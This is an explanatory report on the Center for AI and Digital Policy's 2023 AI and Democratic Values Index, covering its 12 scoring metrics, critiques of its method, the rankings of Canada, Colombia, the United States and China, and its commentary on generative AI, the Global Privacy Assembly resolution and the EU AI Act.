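# The CAIDP AI and Democratic Values Index, 2023 Edition: Rankings, Generative AI and the OpenAI Complaints

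## What the index measures and how it scores a country

*Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* is a yearly survey published by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a non-profit in Washington. It ranks countries by how well their policies on artificial intelligence (AI) respect human rights, the rule of law and democratic government. The 2023 edition appeared on 4 April 2024 and rated 80 countries on 12 questions about what their governments have signed, written into policy or law, and put into practice.

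### The publisher and its clinics

Marc Rotenberg, a veteran privacy campaigner, and Tuan Nguyen, the director of the Michael Dukakis Institute in Boston, launched CAIDP at the institute in the summer of 2020. In the preface to the first edition, CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2020), Rotenberg traces the idea to *Privacy and Human Rights*, a worldwide survey of privacy law that began as a couple of dozen stapled pages and passed 1,100 pages by 2006. Volunteers produced the first AI index in a few months. CAIDP is now a charity incorporated in Washington, with Rotenberg as executive director and Merve Hickok as president. Its donors include private individuals and foundations such as the Omidyar Network and Craig Newmark Philanthropies.

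Much of the research for the index now comes from CAIDP's policy clinics, which are semester-long online courses. According to CAIDP's *AI Policy Clinics*, the courses are free and take about six hours a week, including a lecture on Mondays and a small group on Fridays. To earn the certificate, participants must also pass a 50-question multiple-choice test and sign a statement of professional ethics. Graduates can return for an advanced clinic, where they lead a team and coordinate updates to the country reports. Five people had finished the basic clinic by July 2021, 523 by January 2024 and 1,407 by January 2026.

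### Six editions and their names

The index has grown with the clinics. Boston Global Forum's *The AI Social Contract Index* (2020) announced the first edition, which had that title and covered 30 countries. World Privacy Forum's *WPF commends CAIDP's AI and Democratic Values Index* (2022) gives the date of the second. The dates and figures for the next three come from CAIDP's own release pages of 2023, 2024 and 2025. Rotenberg presented the sixth at a business school event in Toronto (*Internationalization vs. Sovereignty in AI Governance*, 2026).

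| Year covered | Published | Countries | Contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | December 2020 | 30 | 23 named researchers |
| 2021 | 21 February 2022 | 50 | more than 100 |
| 2022 | 10 April 2023 | 75 | more than 200 |
| 2023 | 4 April 2024 | 80 | more than 500 |
| 2024 | 3 April 2025 | 80 | more than 1,000 |
| 2025 | 2026, by 11 May | 90 | 1,483 |

The 2023 edition of the index came out on 4 April 2024. CAIDP named each edition after the year it covered until 2025, when it switched to the year of publication, so its numbering has no "2024" index. The 2023 edition is easily confused with the previous one, because the executive summary of CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values 2022* (2023) lists that report's changes under the heading "The 2023 Edition". A UNESCO official who endorsed the 2023 edition called it the 2024 report.

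### The 12 metrics

CAIDP scores countries on their conduct in international AI standards, human rights and open government. It leaves out patents, publications, investment and effects on employment, so a large AI industry does not raise a country's score.

The 2020 edition gives each question in full, with a rule for marking it. The table follows that wording, shortened in places, and includes several terms that need explaining. The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI Principles in 2019 as non-binding standards for trustworthy AI, and the G20 took them up the same year. The Universal Guidelines for AI are a 2018 civil society text that sets "red lines" against practices such as scoring citizens. The Social Contract for AI is a statement of aspirations from the Boston Global Forum, a sister body of the Dukakis Institute. The Global Privacy Assembly is the international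 conference of data protection authorities.

| | Question (2020 edition) | What decided the mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Has the country endorsed the OECD AI Principles? | Endorsement through the OECD or the G20 |
| 2 | Is the country implementing the OECD AI Principles? | OECD reporting, official documents, press and NGO reports |
| 3 | Has the country endorsed the Universal Declaration of Human Rights? | Endorsement, with an exception for Saudi Arabia |
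| 4 | Is the country implementing the Universal Declaration? | Assessments by human rights organisations |
| 5 | Is there a process for meaningful public participation in national AI policy? | Quality of the opportunity |
| 6 | Are materials on AI policies and practices readily available to the public? | Access to complete and accurate documents |
| 7 | Does the country have an independent agency or mechanism for AI oversight? | Quality and breadth of existing bodies |
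| 8 | Do fairness, accountability, transparency, rule of law and fundamental rights appear in national AI policy? | Explicit wording in the policy |
| 9 | Has the country by law established a right to algorithmic transparency? | Automatic Yes under EU data protection law or the Council of Europe's updated privacy convention |
| 10 | Has the country supported the Universal Guidelines for AI? | Specific limits on uses of AI |
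| 11 | Has the country supported the Social Contract for AI? | Policies with similar aims |
| 12 | Has the data protection agency sponsored the Global Privacy Assembly's AI resolutions of 2018 and 2020? | Yes for both, Partly for one |

A Yes scores 1 point, a Partly scores 0.5, and a No or a U scores 0. CAIDP used U where it could not determine the answer. The 12 marks count equally, and their sum, at most 12, places the country in one of five tiers. In 2020, the middle tier, Tier III, ran from 6.0 to 7.5. CAIDP's interactive map for the 2023 edition, *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values*, shows that the edition kept 12 metrics and the main marks of Yes, Partly and No.

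The highest attainable score in 2020 was 10.5, which Germany received. The scale nominally went higher, but CAIDP held that no country had fully implemented the OECD principles, and it gave no full Yes on metrics 10 and 11 because governments had no formal way to endorse either text. Two metrics barely distinguished between countries, since 29 of the 30 got a Yes for endorsing the Universal Declaration and 29 got a Partly for implementing the OECD principles.

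### What changed by 2023

CAIDP has since changed the list. In the report covering 2022, it made implementation of the UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, a non-binding global standard from 2021, one of its key metrics. The total stayed at 12, so CAIDP must have dropped at least one older question or merged it with another. It also added a 2022 resolution on facial recognition to the Global Privacy Assembly metric.

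CAIDP announced two more changes for the 2023 edition. The first was a more detailed assessment of how far countries carry out the UNESCO Recommendation. The announcement doesn't include a scoring scheme, but CAIDP's later practice suggests what evidence it might use. In *Key Findings from the Artificial Intelligence and Democracy Values Index*, Yoder and Randolph (2025) count a country as making progress when it completes UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology, a review of its legal, social, economic, technical and infrastructural preparedness for AI. Completion is easy to verify and is firmer evidence than a government's declared support, but a country can complete the review without adopting any safeguards.

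The second change added the Global Privacy Assembly's 2023 resolution on generative AI, systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images. The resolution shared a single metric with its predecessors, worth at most 1 point in 12. In 2020 CAIDP gave credit for sponsoring a resolution but not for voting in favour of it, and urged the assembly to let members add their endorsement in later years. The Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2023) lists the European Data Protection Supervisor as sponsor, with authorities from Argentina, France, Germany, Morocco and Switzerland among the co-sponsors. If the 2020 rule still held, a country whose authority had backed the earlier resolutions but was not on this list could lose part of a mark without having changed anything at home.

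### Two rules from the preceding edition

Two scoring rules appear in the summary of the report covering 2022, and both affect how the totals should be read.

Metric 4 concerns human rights practice. In 2020 CAIDP deferred to the reports of Freedom House, Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International. A country widely recognised for defending human rights typically got a Yes, and one in partial compliance a Partly. Some of the marks look odd. Rwanda received a Yes, as Sweden did, while Mexico received only a Partly. From the report covering 2022 onwards, the mark was to follow the labels of Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties. "Free", "Partly Free" and "Not Free" presumably translate into Yes, Partly and No. This rule makes the marks more consistent, because researchers no longer have to draw a single mark from three organisations' reports.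 It also means that one of the 12 metrics measures general political freedom, with no specific connection to AI. The labels still rest on judgement. Freedom House (2024) has analysts propose scores and defend them at review meetings, and it concedes that some subjectivity is unavoidable.

The other rule gave Canada, France, Japan and Korea top marks for implementing the OECD AI Principles because, CAIDP said, they had been central to developing and implementing them. Helping to write a standard is evidence of commitment, but metric 2 is about whether a government follows the standard at home, and in 2020 CAIDP had found no country that fully did. A top mark is worth half a point more than a Partly, which can affect a country's rank. In the 2020 ranking, half a point separated France, Italy and Spain from a group of five countries just below them.

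The two rules probably still applied in the 2023 edition, since CAIDP's announcement lists no changes to the metrics other than the two described above, but CAIDP did not confirm this there.

### An invented country

The example of Arvenia, an invented country, shows how the sum works. It uses the 2020 questions and the later Freedom House rule.

Arvenia gets 2 points for endorsing the OECD AI Principles and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. It gets 2 more because its national AI strategy mentions all five goals in metric 8 and its data protection agency sponsored both privacy resolutions. All 4 points so far are for documents the country has endorsed, sponsored or written.

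Arvenia's record in practice is less consistent. A few government projects reflect the OECD principles (0.5), Freedom House rates the country Partly Free (0.5), and a ministry held a brief consultation on the strategy (0.5). The policy documents are all online (1). Arvenia has no independent body to oversee AI and no law that lets people see the logic behind an automated decision. It has not restricted any use of AI or adopted anything resembling the Social Contract. It scores 0 on those four metrics, so practice contributes 2.5 points and the total is 6.5.

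With 6.5 points, Arvenia would be in the middle of the table, alongside Brazil and India, which the same total put in Tier III in 2020. It would rank there with no AI regulator, no right to an explanation and no forbidden uses, and with more than 60 per cent of its points from texts. Setting up a strong, independent AI regulator would add 1 point, as much as its data protection agency earned by sponsoring two resolutions. If Arvenia had instead built the regulator and passed the transparency law, but had none of the four points for texts, it would score 4.5. This second case is unrealistic, since almost every country gets the point for the Universal Declaration, but the order of the two results fairly reflects the weights.

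### Arguments over the method

Rotenberg defends the scale because it rests on "objective, verifiable actions by national governments". This argument has considerable merit. Signatures and statutes are on the public record, so a second researcher can check the mark, and a government that dislikes its score can see what would raise it. The country reports supply the evidence, and the edition published in 2025 runs to almost 1,500 pages with more than 7,000 footnotes. Pam Dixon of the World Privacy Forum, who contributed to the first two editions, valued the comparison of written strategies with what happens in practice.

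The defence fits some metrics much better than others. Two people would agree on whether a country has endorsed the OECD principles, but they might well disagree on whether a consultation was "meaningful". The 2020 method distinguished Yes from Partly by the quality of the opportunity to take part, and offered Switzerland as a model. The easiest facts to verify also take governments the least effort to produce. The OECD (2024) counted 46 adherents to its principles by December 2023, its 38 members and eight others, so the point for endorsement is not rare. CAIDP acknowledged the difficulty from the start, writing in 2020 that far more information existed on what governments intended to do than on what they had done.

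Equal weighting is also a choice. *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (2024), a study of a different ranking, the Global AI Index, warns of two problems with such sums. Strength on one indicator can compensate for failure on another, as Arvenia's signatures made up for its missing regulator. Indicators can also overlap, so that one underlying fact counts twice. For example, CAIDP's own notes report that marks for public access to documents often matched those for public participation.

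The scale is also coarse. It runs from 0 to 12 in half-point steps, which allows only 25 possible totals for 80 countries, so many will tie. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024), which describes Stanford's ranking of national AI strength, cautions that countries below the top few sit close together and that slight changes in weighting can shift their ranks considerably. This caution applies even more to CAIDP's shorter scale. A difference of one place or half a point is weak evidence that one country governs AI better than another. Comparing tiers is safer, except for countries near a tier boundary.

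Contributors who learned the field from CAIDP are unlikely to question its choice of metrics. CAIDP called the 500 contributors to the 2023 edition AI policy experts, but its page for the next edition describes the 1,000 contributors as participants in its clinics. CAIDP therefore recruits the assessors, teaches them which standards matter, certifies them and publishes their findings. However, volunteers from many countries bring languages and local knowledge that a small office in Washington would lack, and the 2020 drafts went through weekly discussion and outside review.

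That choice partly reflects CAIDP's own aims. It describes itself as a research and advocacy organization, and its stated goals include promoting the Universal Guidelines for AI, which was one of the 12 metrics in 2020. Metric 11 was tied even more closely to CAIDP, because its co-founder, Nguyen, had prepared the Social Contract. The intergovernmental standards on the list have much broader backing, and any index of democratic values has to choose which values to use. A high score is still best read as agreement with a particular programme for governing AI.

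*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), a comparable project, reports an independent statistical pre-audit and a robustness assessment, which checks whether a ranking holds up when the assumptions change. Its method document also states that the index does not directly assess whether governance measures work. CAIDP's 2020 method chapter describes no such statistical test, and CAIDP also made errors in adding up some scores. Italy's printed marks add up to 9.5, but its published score is 9.0. Poland has 7.0 in one table and 6.5 in another. Russia's marks add up to 6.0, but CAIDP printed 5.0, which put Russia in Tier IV instead of Tier III.

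## How Canada, Colombia, the United States and China fared

Canada, Japan, Korea, Colombia, Slovenia and the Netherlands ranked highest of the 80 countries in the 2023 edition. CAIDP named all six in the headline of its press release, and some may well have tied because the scale is so coarse. The first four had also led the previous edition, which ranked 75 countries. Neither the United States nor Germany, the leader in 2020, was among the top six.

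CAIDP's rules largely determine what a country could earn on the first four metrics. The table shows the marks that those rules, combined with Freedom House's labels at the time, imply for the four countries. CAIDP's researchers may have given different marks in places.

| Metric | Canada | Colombia | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsed the OECD AI Principles | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the G20 |
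| Implemented the OECD AI Principles | Yes, by special rule | Probably Partly | Probably Partly | Partly or No |
| Endorsed the Universal Declaration | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Implemented the Universal Declaration | Yes (Free) | Yes (Free) | Yes (Free) | No (Not Free) |
| Points out of 4 | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2 or 2.5 |

China is at most two points behind Canada here, and Colombia has the same score as the United States. The larger differences must come from the other eight metrics, which cover matters such as public participation, independent oversight and algorithmic transparency.

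### Canada

Canada ranked first without a general AI law. Its proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) would have regulated AI systems according to their risk. A parliamentary committee was still studying the bill when the 2023 edition came out. The bill died in early 2025 along with the Trudeau government, according to Fung's *Canada's Consultation for AI Strategy Sidelines Public Interest*.

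The lack of a comprehensive AI law lowered Canada's score less than one might expect, because no metric gives a point for such a law in itself. In his 2026 talk in Toronto, Rotenberg credited Canada with strong privacy law, a directive on automated decision-making in the public sector, and a privacy commissioner who has investigated OpenAI and the facial recognition company Clearview AI. The directive dates from 2019, so it could already count in the 2023 edition. It is relevant to the algorithmic transparency metric, but it covers only the federal government's own systems, and the metric's 2020 wording required a right established by law. The commissioner's work is relevant to the independent oversight metric, but only where an AI system handles personal data. On this evidence, "Partly" seems the natural mark for both metrics.

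Canada was also one of four countries, with Japan, Korea and France, to receive a special top mark for implementing the OECD principles. Canada, Japan and Korea reached the leading group but France did not, so the extra half point alone can't explain Canada's place there.

Canada's record is weakest on public participation. In its *AIDA Priority Recommendations Package*, OpenMedia, a Canadian digital rights group, accused the government of not meaningfully consulting anyone outside the AI industry before it introduced the bill, and singled out the failure to consult First Nations and other Indigenous peoples. Law360's *Civil liberties groups express fundamental rights concerns over proposed AI legislation* reports a similar complaint and an objection to AIDA's exemption for AI tools that private companies build exclusively for national security agencies. Relations had not improved by autumn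 2025. When the government held a 30-day "national sprint" consultation on AI, 160 organisations responded by launching their own, according to ICLMG (2026), a civil liberties coalition.

These accounts come from campaigners, and the parliamentary committee did at least hear from critics of the bill. But the campaigners represent the groups that CAIDP wants governments to involve. Rotenberg said in Toronto that countries that exclude civil society cannot reach Tier I, so CAIDP must judge Canada's consultations much more favorably than these Canadian groups do.

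Rotenberg's slides are also inconsistent about AIDA. He lists the bill as "in progress" among Canada's strengths, but elsewhere in the slides he writes that it failed and that Canada's rank reflects existing strengths instead. He still recommends that Canada enact it, more than a year after it failed.

A high ranking for Canada is reasonable on metrics that favour privacy law, rules for government and international commitments, but it is poor evidence that Canadian law constrains AI companies. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) studied jurisdictions, including Canada, that have influence over AI but host no frontier developer. It found that none of them outside the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models.

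### Colombia

Colombia has a small AI industry, but this does not affect its score. In 2023 it had policies built around the standards that CAIDP uses. It belongs to the OECD and has had a national policy on digital transformation and AI since 2019. CMS, an international law firm, notes that Colombia's AI policy and its 2025 draft bill refer explicitly to the OECD principles and the UNESCO Recommendation. Colombia also has a general data protection law, which the United States lacks at the federal level.

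The human rights metric also helped Colombia. Freedom House moved the country from Partly Free to Free in March 2023, which added half a point under CAIDP's rule. But the World Justice Project ranked Colombia 94th of 142 countries on the rule of law in 2023, including 89th for fundamental rights and 129th for order and security. Colombia did far better on open government, ranking 36th in the world and fourth of 32 countries in its region. CAIDP's metrics for public participation and access to documents measure something close to open government, so good marks on those two are believable.

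It is harder to give Colombia credit for oversight. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial intelligence authority governance in Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2025), the bill the government resubmitted in July 2025 would make a ministry the country's AI authority. A ministry is hardly an independent agency, and this arrangement was still only a proposal two years after the period the edition covered. In August 2026, *Colombia is Preparing a Poor Copy of the EU's AI Act* (Arias Rivera, 2026) described another bill, then before the lower house of Congress.

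Colombia was also slow to complete UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology, which CAIDP's editors treat as progress on the UNESCO Recommendation. Yoder and Randolph's list of countries that had completed it by May 2025 includes Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Uruguay, but not Colombia, Canada, Japan or Korea. Of the six leading countries in the 2023 edition, only the Netherlands is on the list, and it completed the assessment after the 2025 edition had come out.

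Some of Colombia's firmer safeguards are more recent. Chambers' *From Code to Constitution* describes Constitutional Court decisions requiring transparency and accountability when authorities use algorithms. The OECD lists instructions from the data protection authority on handling personal data in AI systems. Colombia's 2023 rank was persuasive as a measure of how closely its policies followed international texts, but much less so as a measure of how well the country protected people.

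### The United States

The United States was in Tier III in the first edition. In slides on that edition, Rotenberg attributed this to an opaque policy process and the lack of a privacy law. Boston Global Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values Index 2021* (2022) reported that the country had made progress by the second edition. CAIDP's highlights for 2022 included the "AI Bill of Rights", a set of non-binding White House principles.

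For 2023, CAIDP credited the United States with setting out AI regulations for public agencies and joining international initiatives. The regulations are probably President Biden's executive order of October 2023 and the draft instructions to federal agencies that followed. The United States also rejoined UNESCO, which wrote one of CAIDP's main standards, in July 2023 after an absence of several years.

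None of this was legislation. Hickok told a House hearing in March 2023 that the United States lacked guardrails and "the laws that we need". The executive order did not fill that gap, because any later president could revoke it, as President Trump did in January 2025.

In the 2026 edition CAIDP moved the United States down to Tier III. Rotenberg gave these reasons:

- the revocation of Biden's order
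- withdrawal from 66 international organisations, including important AI governance bodies
- an agenda of "AI dominance" and deregulation
- the end of AI safety research programmes at federal agencies
- the rollback of requirements for algorithmic accountability and transparency
- withdrawal from engagement with the Council of Europe AI treaty, a 2024 convention on AI, human rights and democracy that is the first binding AI treaty

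Most of these are policy changes, and several correspond to metrics in the index. Revoking the order and the transparency requirements plausibly lowers the marks for implementing the OECD principles and for algorithmic transparency. No metric obviously covers the end of safety research, so it may affect CAIDP's commentary more than the score.

The United States' other marks are much harder to lose. *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026), Freedom House's annual survey, gives the country 81 points out of 100, down from 84 a year earlier, but still labels it Free, so its mark for human rights should not change. The United States endorsed the OECD principles in 2019 and signed the treaty in 2024, and Rotenberg still counts it among the treaty's 45 signatories. If CAIDP awards points for endorsement based on signature alone, the United States keeps those points even though, in Rotenberg's view, its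 government has effectively abandoned the commitments.

State legislation may also have limited the United States' fall. Whitford (2026), in *States help buoy US's ranking in global AI policy index*, suggests this may explain the country's middling position. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that state legislatures passed a record number of AI-related bills while federal policy moved towards deregulation. The fall is convincing as a judgement on the federal government. How much credit a country should get for laws that cover only some of its people is a separate question, and a single national score does not show how much those laws counted.

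### China

When the 2023 edition appeared, China had more binding rules on AI than Canada, Colombia or the United States. Its rules for public generative AI services had taken effect in August 2023. In its highlights for the year, CAIDP noted a "legislative package on AI" and the launch of a Global AI Initiative, China's proposal for international cooperation. The rules did little to improve China's rank, and CAIDP placed it in Tier IV in both the first edition and the 2026 edition.

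The human rights metric is the clearest cause of China's low score, because a Not Free rating earns no points. China also lacks independent oversight of AI. Its AI regulators answer to the government and the Communist Party, and Boston Global Forum's headline on the 2021 index raised doubts about independent oversight. A third weakness is China's limits on the use of AI. In 2020, Rotenberg attributed the Tier IV rating to the widespread use of scoring and face surveillance to track political opponents in Hong Kong and minorities such as the Uyghurs. The Universal Guidelines, then one of the metrics, prohibit this kind of scoring.

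China probably received some points for transparency, since its rules on recommendation algorithms give users some information and control. Rotenberg described the algorithmic transparency in a more recent Chinese regulation as "limited", and also listed state control and content moderation among that regulation's main provisions. CAIDP gives points for rules that protect people's rights, including against the state, which helps explain how a country can regulate heavily and still score badly.

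China's low rank is persuasive on those terms, but the tier groups together very different political systems. In 2026 Tier IV included China and Russia, which Freedom House labels Not Free, as well as India, which has competitive elections and had been in Tier III in 2020.

### Who stayed at the top

Only Canada appears in every leading group from the 2021 edition onwards. The rows are ordered by the year each edition covered. CAIDP named the 2025 edition's leaders in a headline, as it had in earlier releases. The 2020 and 2026 lists show Tier I countries.

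| Year covered | Countries rated | Leading group |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 30 | Germany |
| 2021 | 50 | Canada, Germany, Italy, Korea |
| 2022 | 75 | Canada, Japan, Korea, Colombia |
| 2023 | 80 | Canada, Japan, Korea, Colombia, Slovenia, Netherlands |
| 2024 (2025 edition) | 80 | Canada, Japan, Korea, Netherlands, United Kingdom |
| 2025 (2026 edition) | 90 | Canada, Japan, Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland, United Kingdom |

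Colombia and Slovenia dropped out of the headline in 2025, but this may reflect only a small difference in points, since a country can leave the headline without changing tier. Korea's fall from Tier I in 2026 is more striking because it had passed a general AI law in January 2025, which Canada had failed to do. Yoder and Randolph describe the Korean law as creating duties for AI in high-impact sectors such as healthcare.

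Changes in the metrics may explain this. Between 2020 and 2026, metric 10 changed from the Universal Guidelines to endorsement of the Council of Europe treaty, and metric 11 from the Social Contract to implementation of the UNESCO Recommendation. Rotenberg's 2026 list also includes public participation twice, as metrics 5 and 8. This is presumably a mistake, because metric 8 previously covered fairness and other values in national policy.

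The treaty opened for signature in September 2024, so signing it could not have helped any country in the 2023 edition. Rotenberg mentions signing it among the strengths of five of the six Tier I countries in 2026, and the EU's signature covers the sixth, the Netherlands. Korea is not among the signatories he names. Schwab and colleagues point out that Japan took part in negotiating the treaty but no country from continental East Asia did, which excludes Korea. If Korea had still not signed, it would have fallen behind the signatories on the new metric without weakening any of its domestic policies.

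The rise of the United Kingdom, Norway and Switzerland reflects changes in both policy and scoring. Their governments chose to sign a treaty, but signing raised their scores only because CAIDP had made the treaty a metric. Some of the other reasons Rotenberg gives, such as Switzerland's neutrality and Geneva's role as a centre of AI governance, don't match any metric. The United States is the clearest example of a country that moved because its policy changed. If the tiers still depend on a country's own points, as they did in 2020, adding ten countries to the survey doesn't explain any of these moves between tiers.

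### Other ways to rank the same countries

Countries rank very differently when they are judged on capacity. *Government AI Readiness Index 2023* (2024) uses 39 indicators in 10 dimensions to estimate how ready governments are to use AI in public services. According to Statista, the United States came first with 84.8 points, followed by Singapore, the United Kingdom and Finland, and China came 16th. None of these five countries was in CAIDP's leading group for 2023. A strong technology sector and good infrastructure raise a country's readiness score, but CAIDP deliberately ignores them. *Government AI Readiness Index 2023* also warns that its breadth often makes it impossible to link a change in score to a particular policy. CAIDP's results are easier to trace to policies because they are based on only 12 marks, as the American case shows.

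The Global Index on Responsible AI is more similar to CAIDP's index because it also starts from human rights. Digital Government's *Netherlands Takes First Place in the Global Index on Responsible AI* (2024), a Dutch government article, reports that the Netherlands ranked first among 138 countries in the first edition. CAIDP had put the Netherlands in its leading group three months earlier.

The two indices agree much less about Canada. Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026) scored 135 countries out of 100 in the second edition of the *Global Index on Responsible AI* and found an average of about 35. Of the two countries in Northern America, Canada and the United States, one scored 55.1 and the other 53.3. At least 16 European countries scored 59.8 or more, and the top countries in Latin America and in Asia and Oceania also scored above 55.1, so Canada ranked 19th at best. Less than two points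 separated Canada from the United States, whereas CAIDP places them two tiers apart. Timing may explain part of this difference, because Adams and colleagues' evidence ends in September 2025.

Scores also depend on which topics an index covers. Adams and colleagues assess protections for workers, on which Northern America averages 23.9 points and Europe 53.9, and access to redress, on which the averages are 34.3 and 55.0. Northern America leads on disclosure of the algorithms that governments use, with 69.4 points to Europe's 21.5. Canada's directive on automated decisions is the kind of measure that would help there. CAIDP has no separate metric for labour protection, so a weakness in that area barely lowers Canada's score.

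Adams and colleagues also subtract points when they find credible evidence that a government has used AI in ways that pose an unacceptable risk to rights. They did so for 35 countries, but they admit that a government responsible for serious violations can still score relatively well. CAIDP's list has no such penalty, so surveillance of the kind Rotenberg described in China can lower a score only through broader metrics, such as the Freedom House label. China's label would be the same if it had never used AI.

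## What the edition said about generative AI and the EU AI Act

Generative AI affected only part of one metric in the 2023 edition, but the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) put it first in its commentary. In its April 2023 press release for the report covering 2022, CAIDP listed generative AI last of 11 policy highlights and called it an "emerging" issue. A year later, CAIDP listed it first of eight, under the heading "Generative AI Released, AI Governance Moves to Center Stage". The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, came second.

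### From last place to first

Generative AI's low place in April 2023 was partly due to timing, since OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, with only a month left in the year under review. The report's executive summary has seven findings and eight recommendations, none of which mentions generative AI. They concern older worries such as facial recognition in public spaces, autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, and the use of AI in sentencing and hiring. The attention of the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) had already shifted by the time of the press release. Less than two weeks earlier, it had complained about OpenAI to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency.

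The press release for the 2023 edition, from the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), lists its highlights as headlines and makes no recommendations on generative AI. The programme for the launch event (CAIDP, 2024) lists Guido Scorza of the Italian data protection authority as the first keynote speaker. His authority had temporarily blocked ChatGPT in Italy in spring 2023 over its handling of personal data. Choosing him suggests that CAIDP thought existing privacy law could already be applied to generative AI. An afternoon roundtable brought together American and European policymakers, but generative AI does not appear in any of its listed questions.

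CAIDP made similar arguments to European regulators. It sent two sets of comments on generative AI to the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection authority. One called for strict regulation to protect individual rights. The other concerned purpose specification, the principle that an organisation must state why it collects personal data and keep to that purpose. Large language models fit this principle badly because developers train them on text that people published for other reasons. CAIDP also responded to the French competition authority's consultation on generative AI.

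For the 2025 edition, the Center for AI and Digital Policy no longer used the term "generative AI" in its lists of eight developments and seven recommendations. The recommendations applied to AI systems in general and included human oversight and rules on who is liable for harm.

### The privacy authorities' resolution

The Global Privacy Assembly adopted the resolution on generative AI that CAIDP added to its metrics in Bermuda on 20 October 2023. CNIL, the French data protection authority, reports in *45th Global Privacy Assembly* that the Assembly's members are authorities from more than 80 countries and that the meeting produced seven resolutions. The generative AI resolution came from a working group. According to the Assembly's *Working Group on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the group was concerned about companies releasing these systems to the public,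 often without assessing them first.

In the resolution, the Global Privacy Assembly applied nine established principles to generative AI: lawful basis, purpose specification, data minimisation, accuracy, transparency, security, privacy by design, the rights of individuals, and accountability. Several would affect how companies build models:

- Developers need a legal basis for using personal data even when it is publicly accessible.
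- They may train on personal data only if the system's purpose requires it, and only after an impact assessment.
- They should document the sources of their datasets, the licences that cover them and any filtering.
- They should let outside auditors assess how a model works and test its outputs for inaccuracy and bias.

Strictly enforcing the first two would disrupt ordinary practice, since developers have trained large models on text collected in bulk from the web. But the assembly has no power over companies. Its members committed to enforcing existing law, sharing information and coordinating their work.

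If the 2020 rule still held, a data protection authority earned credit for co-sponsoring the text by October 2023, even if it had not issued guidance or investigated anyone. The list of co-sponsors has 19 names. Of the six leading countries in the 2023 edition, Canada, Japan and Korea had authorities on the list, while Colombia, Slovenia and the Netherlands did not. Colombia's authority belonged to the working group that produced the text but did not co-sponsor it. The three countries without a co-sponsor therefore either missed part of a mark or benefited from a looser rule. By 2026, Rotenberg was calling the metric "Endorsed AI Privacy Guidance", which could cover more than sponsorship.

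Sponsorship is weak evidence of how a country governs generative AI. The data protection authorities of France, Germany and Italy co-sponsored the resolution. A month later, as Fortune (2023) reported, the three governments opposed binding rules on foundation models, the large models that underlie products such as ChatGPT. They wanted companies such as OpenAI to regulate themselves. An independent authority can disagree with its government, but the index credits the country for the authority's sponsorship. By contrast, the US FTC was in the working group but did not co-sponsor the resolution, even though it had opened an investigation into OpenAI in July 2023.

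The sponsors include some active regulators, among them the Italian authority and the Canadian commissioner who investigated OpenAI. The Global Privacy Assembly also followed up on its resolution. Its *Interim report on the work conducted by the AIWG members* (2024) covers regulation, guidance, enforcement, and "sandboxes" in which organisations can test systems under supervision. The Future of Privacy Forum (2025) describes later resolutions on training data and on human oversight of automated decisions. Readers would learn much more about a country from a count of guidance and enforcement actions than from a count of sponsors, though it would still mainly cover personal data and leave out issues such as copyright.

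### The EU AI Act in April 2024

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Negotiators for the Commission, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, reached a political deal on 8 December 2023 after 36 hours of talks that began with 21 open issues, according to a Euractiv report reproduced on CAIDP's page *EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. Parliament adopted the text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, according to *EU* (2024), a statement by the free expression group ARTICLE 19. CAIDP's headline of 4 April called the Act "finalized" and "adopted", but the Council did not give its final approval until May.

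The Act sorts AI systems by the risk they pose, as the European Parliament (2024) explains in a briefing. It bans practices that pose an unacceptable risk, such as social scoring. High-risk systems, which include software for screening job applicants, must meet requirements before they can enter the EU market. Limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, are subject to duties to inform users, and minimal-risk systems are subject to no further duties.

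General-purpose models have separate rules because one model can have both harmless and high-risk uses. Their providers must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the training content, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of models with "high-impact capabilities" that could pose a systemic risk have stricter duties, including evaluating the models and reporting serious incidents.

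CAIDP supported the Act from the start but wanted a stricter version. The table compares some of its demands during the negotiations with the final law.

| CAIDP's demand | The final Act |
|---|---|
| Apply bans to companies as well as public bodies | Bans social scoring by both |
| Ban predictive policing | Bans predictions about individuals based solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Ban emotion recognition | Bans it at work and in education, with medical and safety exceptions |
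| Ban biometric categorisation | Bans sorting people by traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation |
| Remove the national security exclusion | Keeps the exclusion |
| Require independent third-party audits | Lets many providers of high-risk systems assess themselves |
| Regulate general-purpose AI | Does so |
| Require the termination of systems no longer under human control | Requires that people can stop a high-risk system, but creates no general duty to shut one down |

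CAIDP's clearest success was on general-purpose AI, where the outcome had been in doubt two weeks before the deal. It got partial versions of several bans but did not get what it wanted on national security or independent audits.

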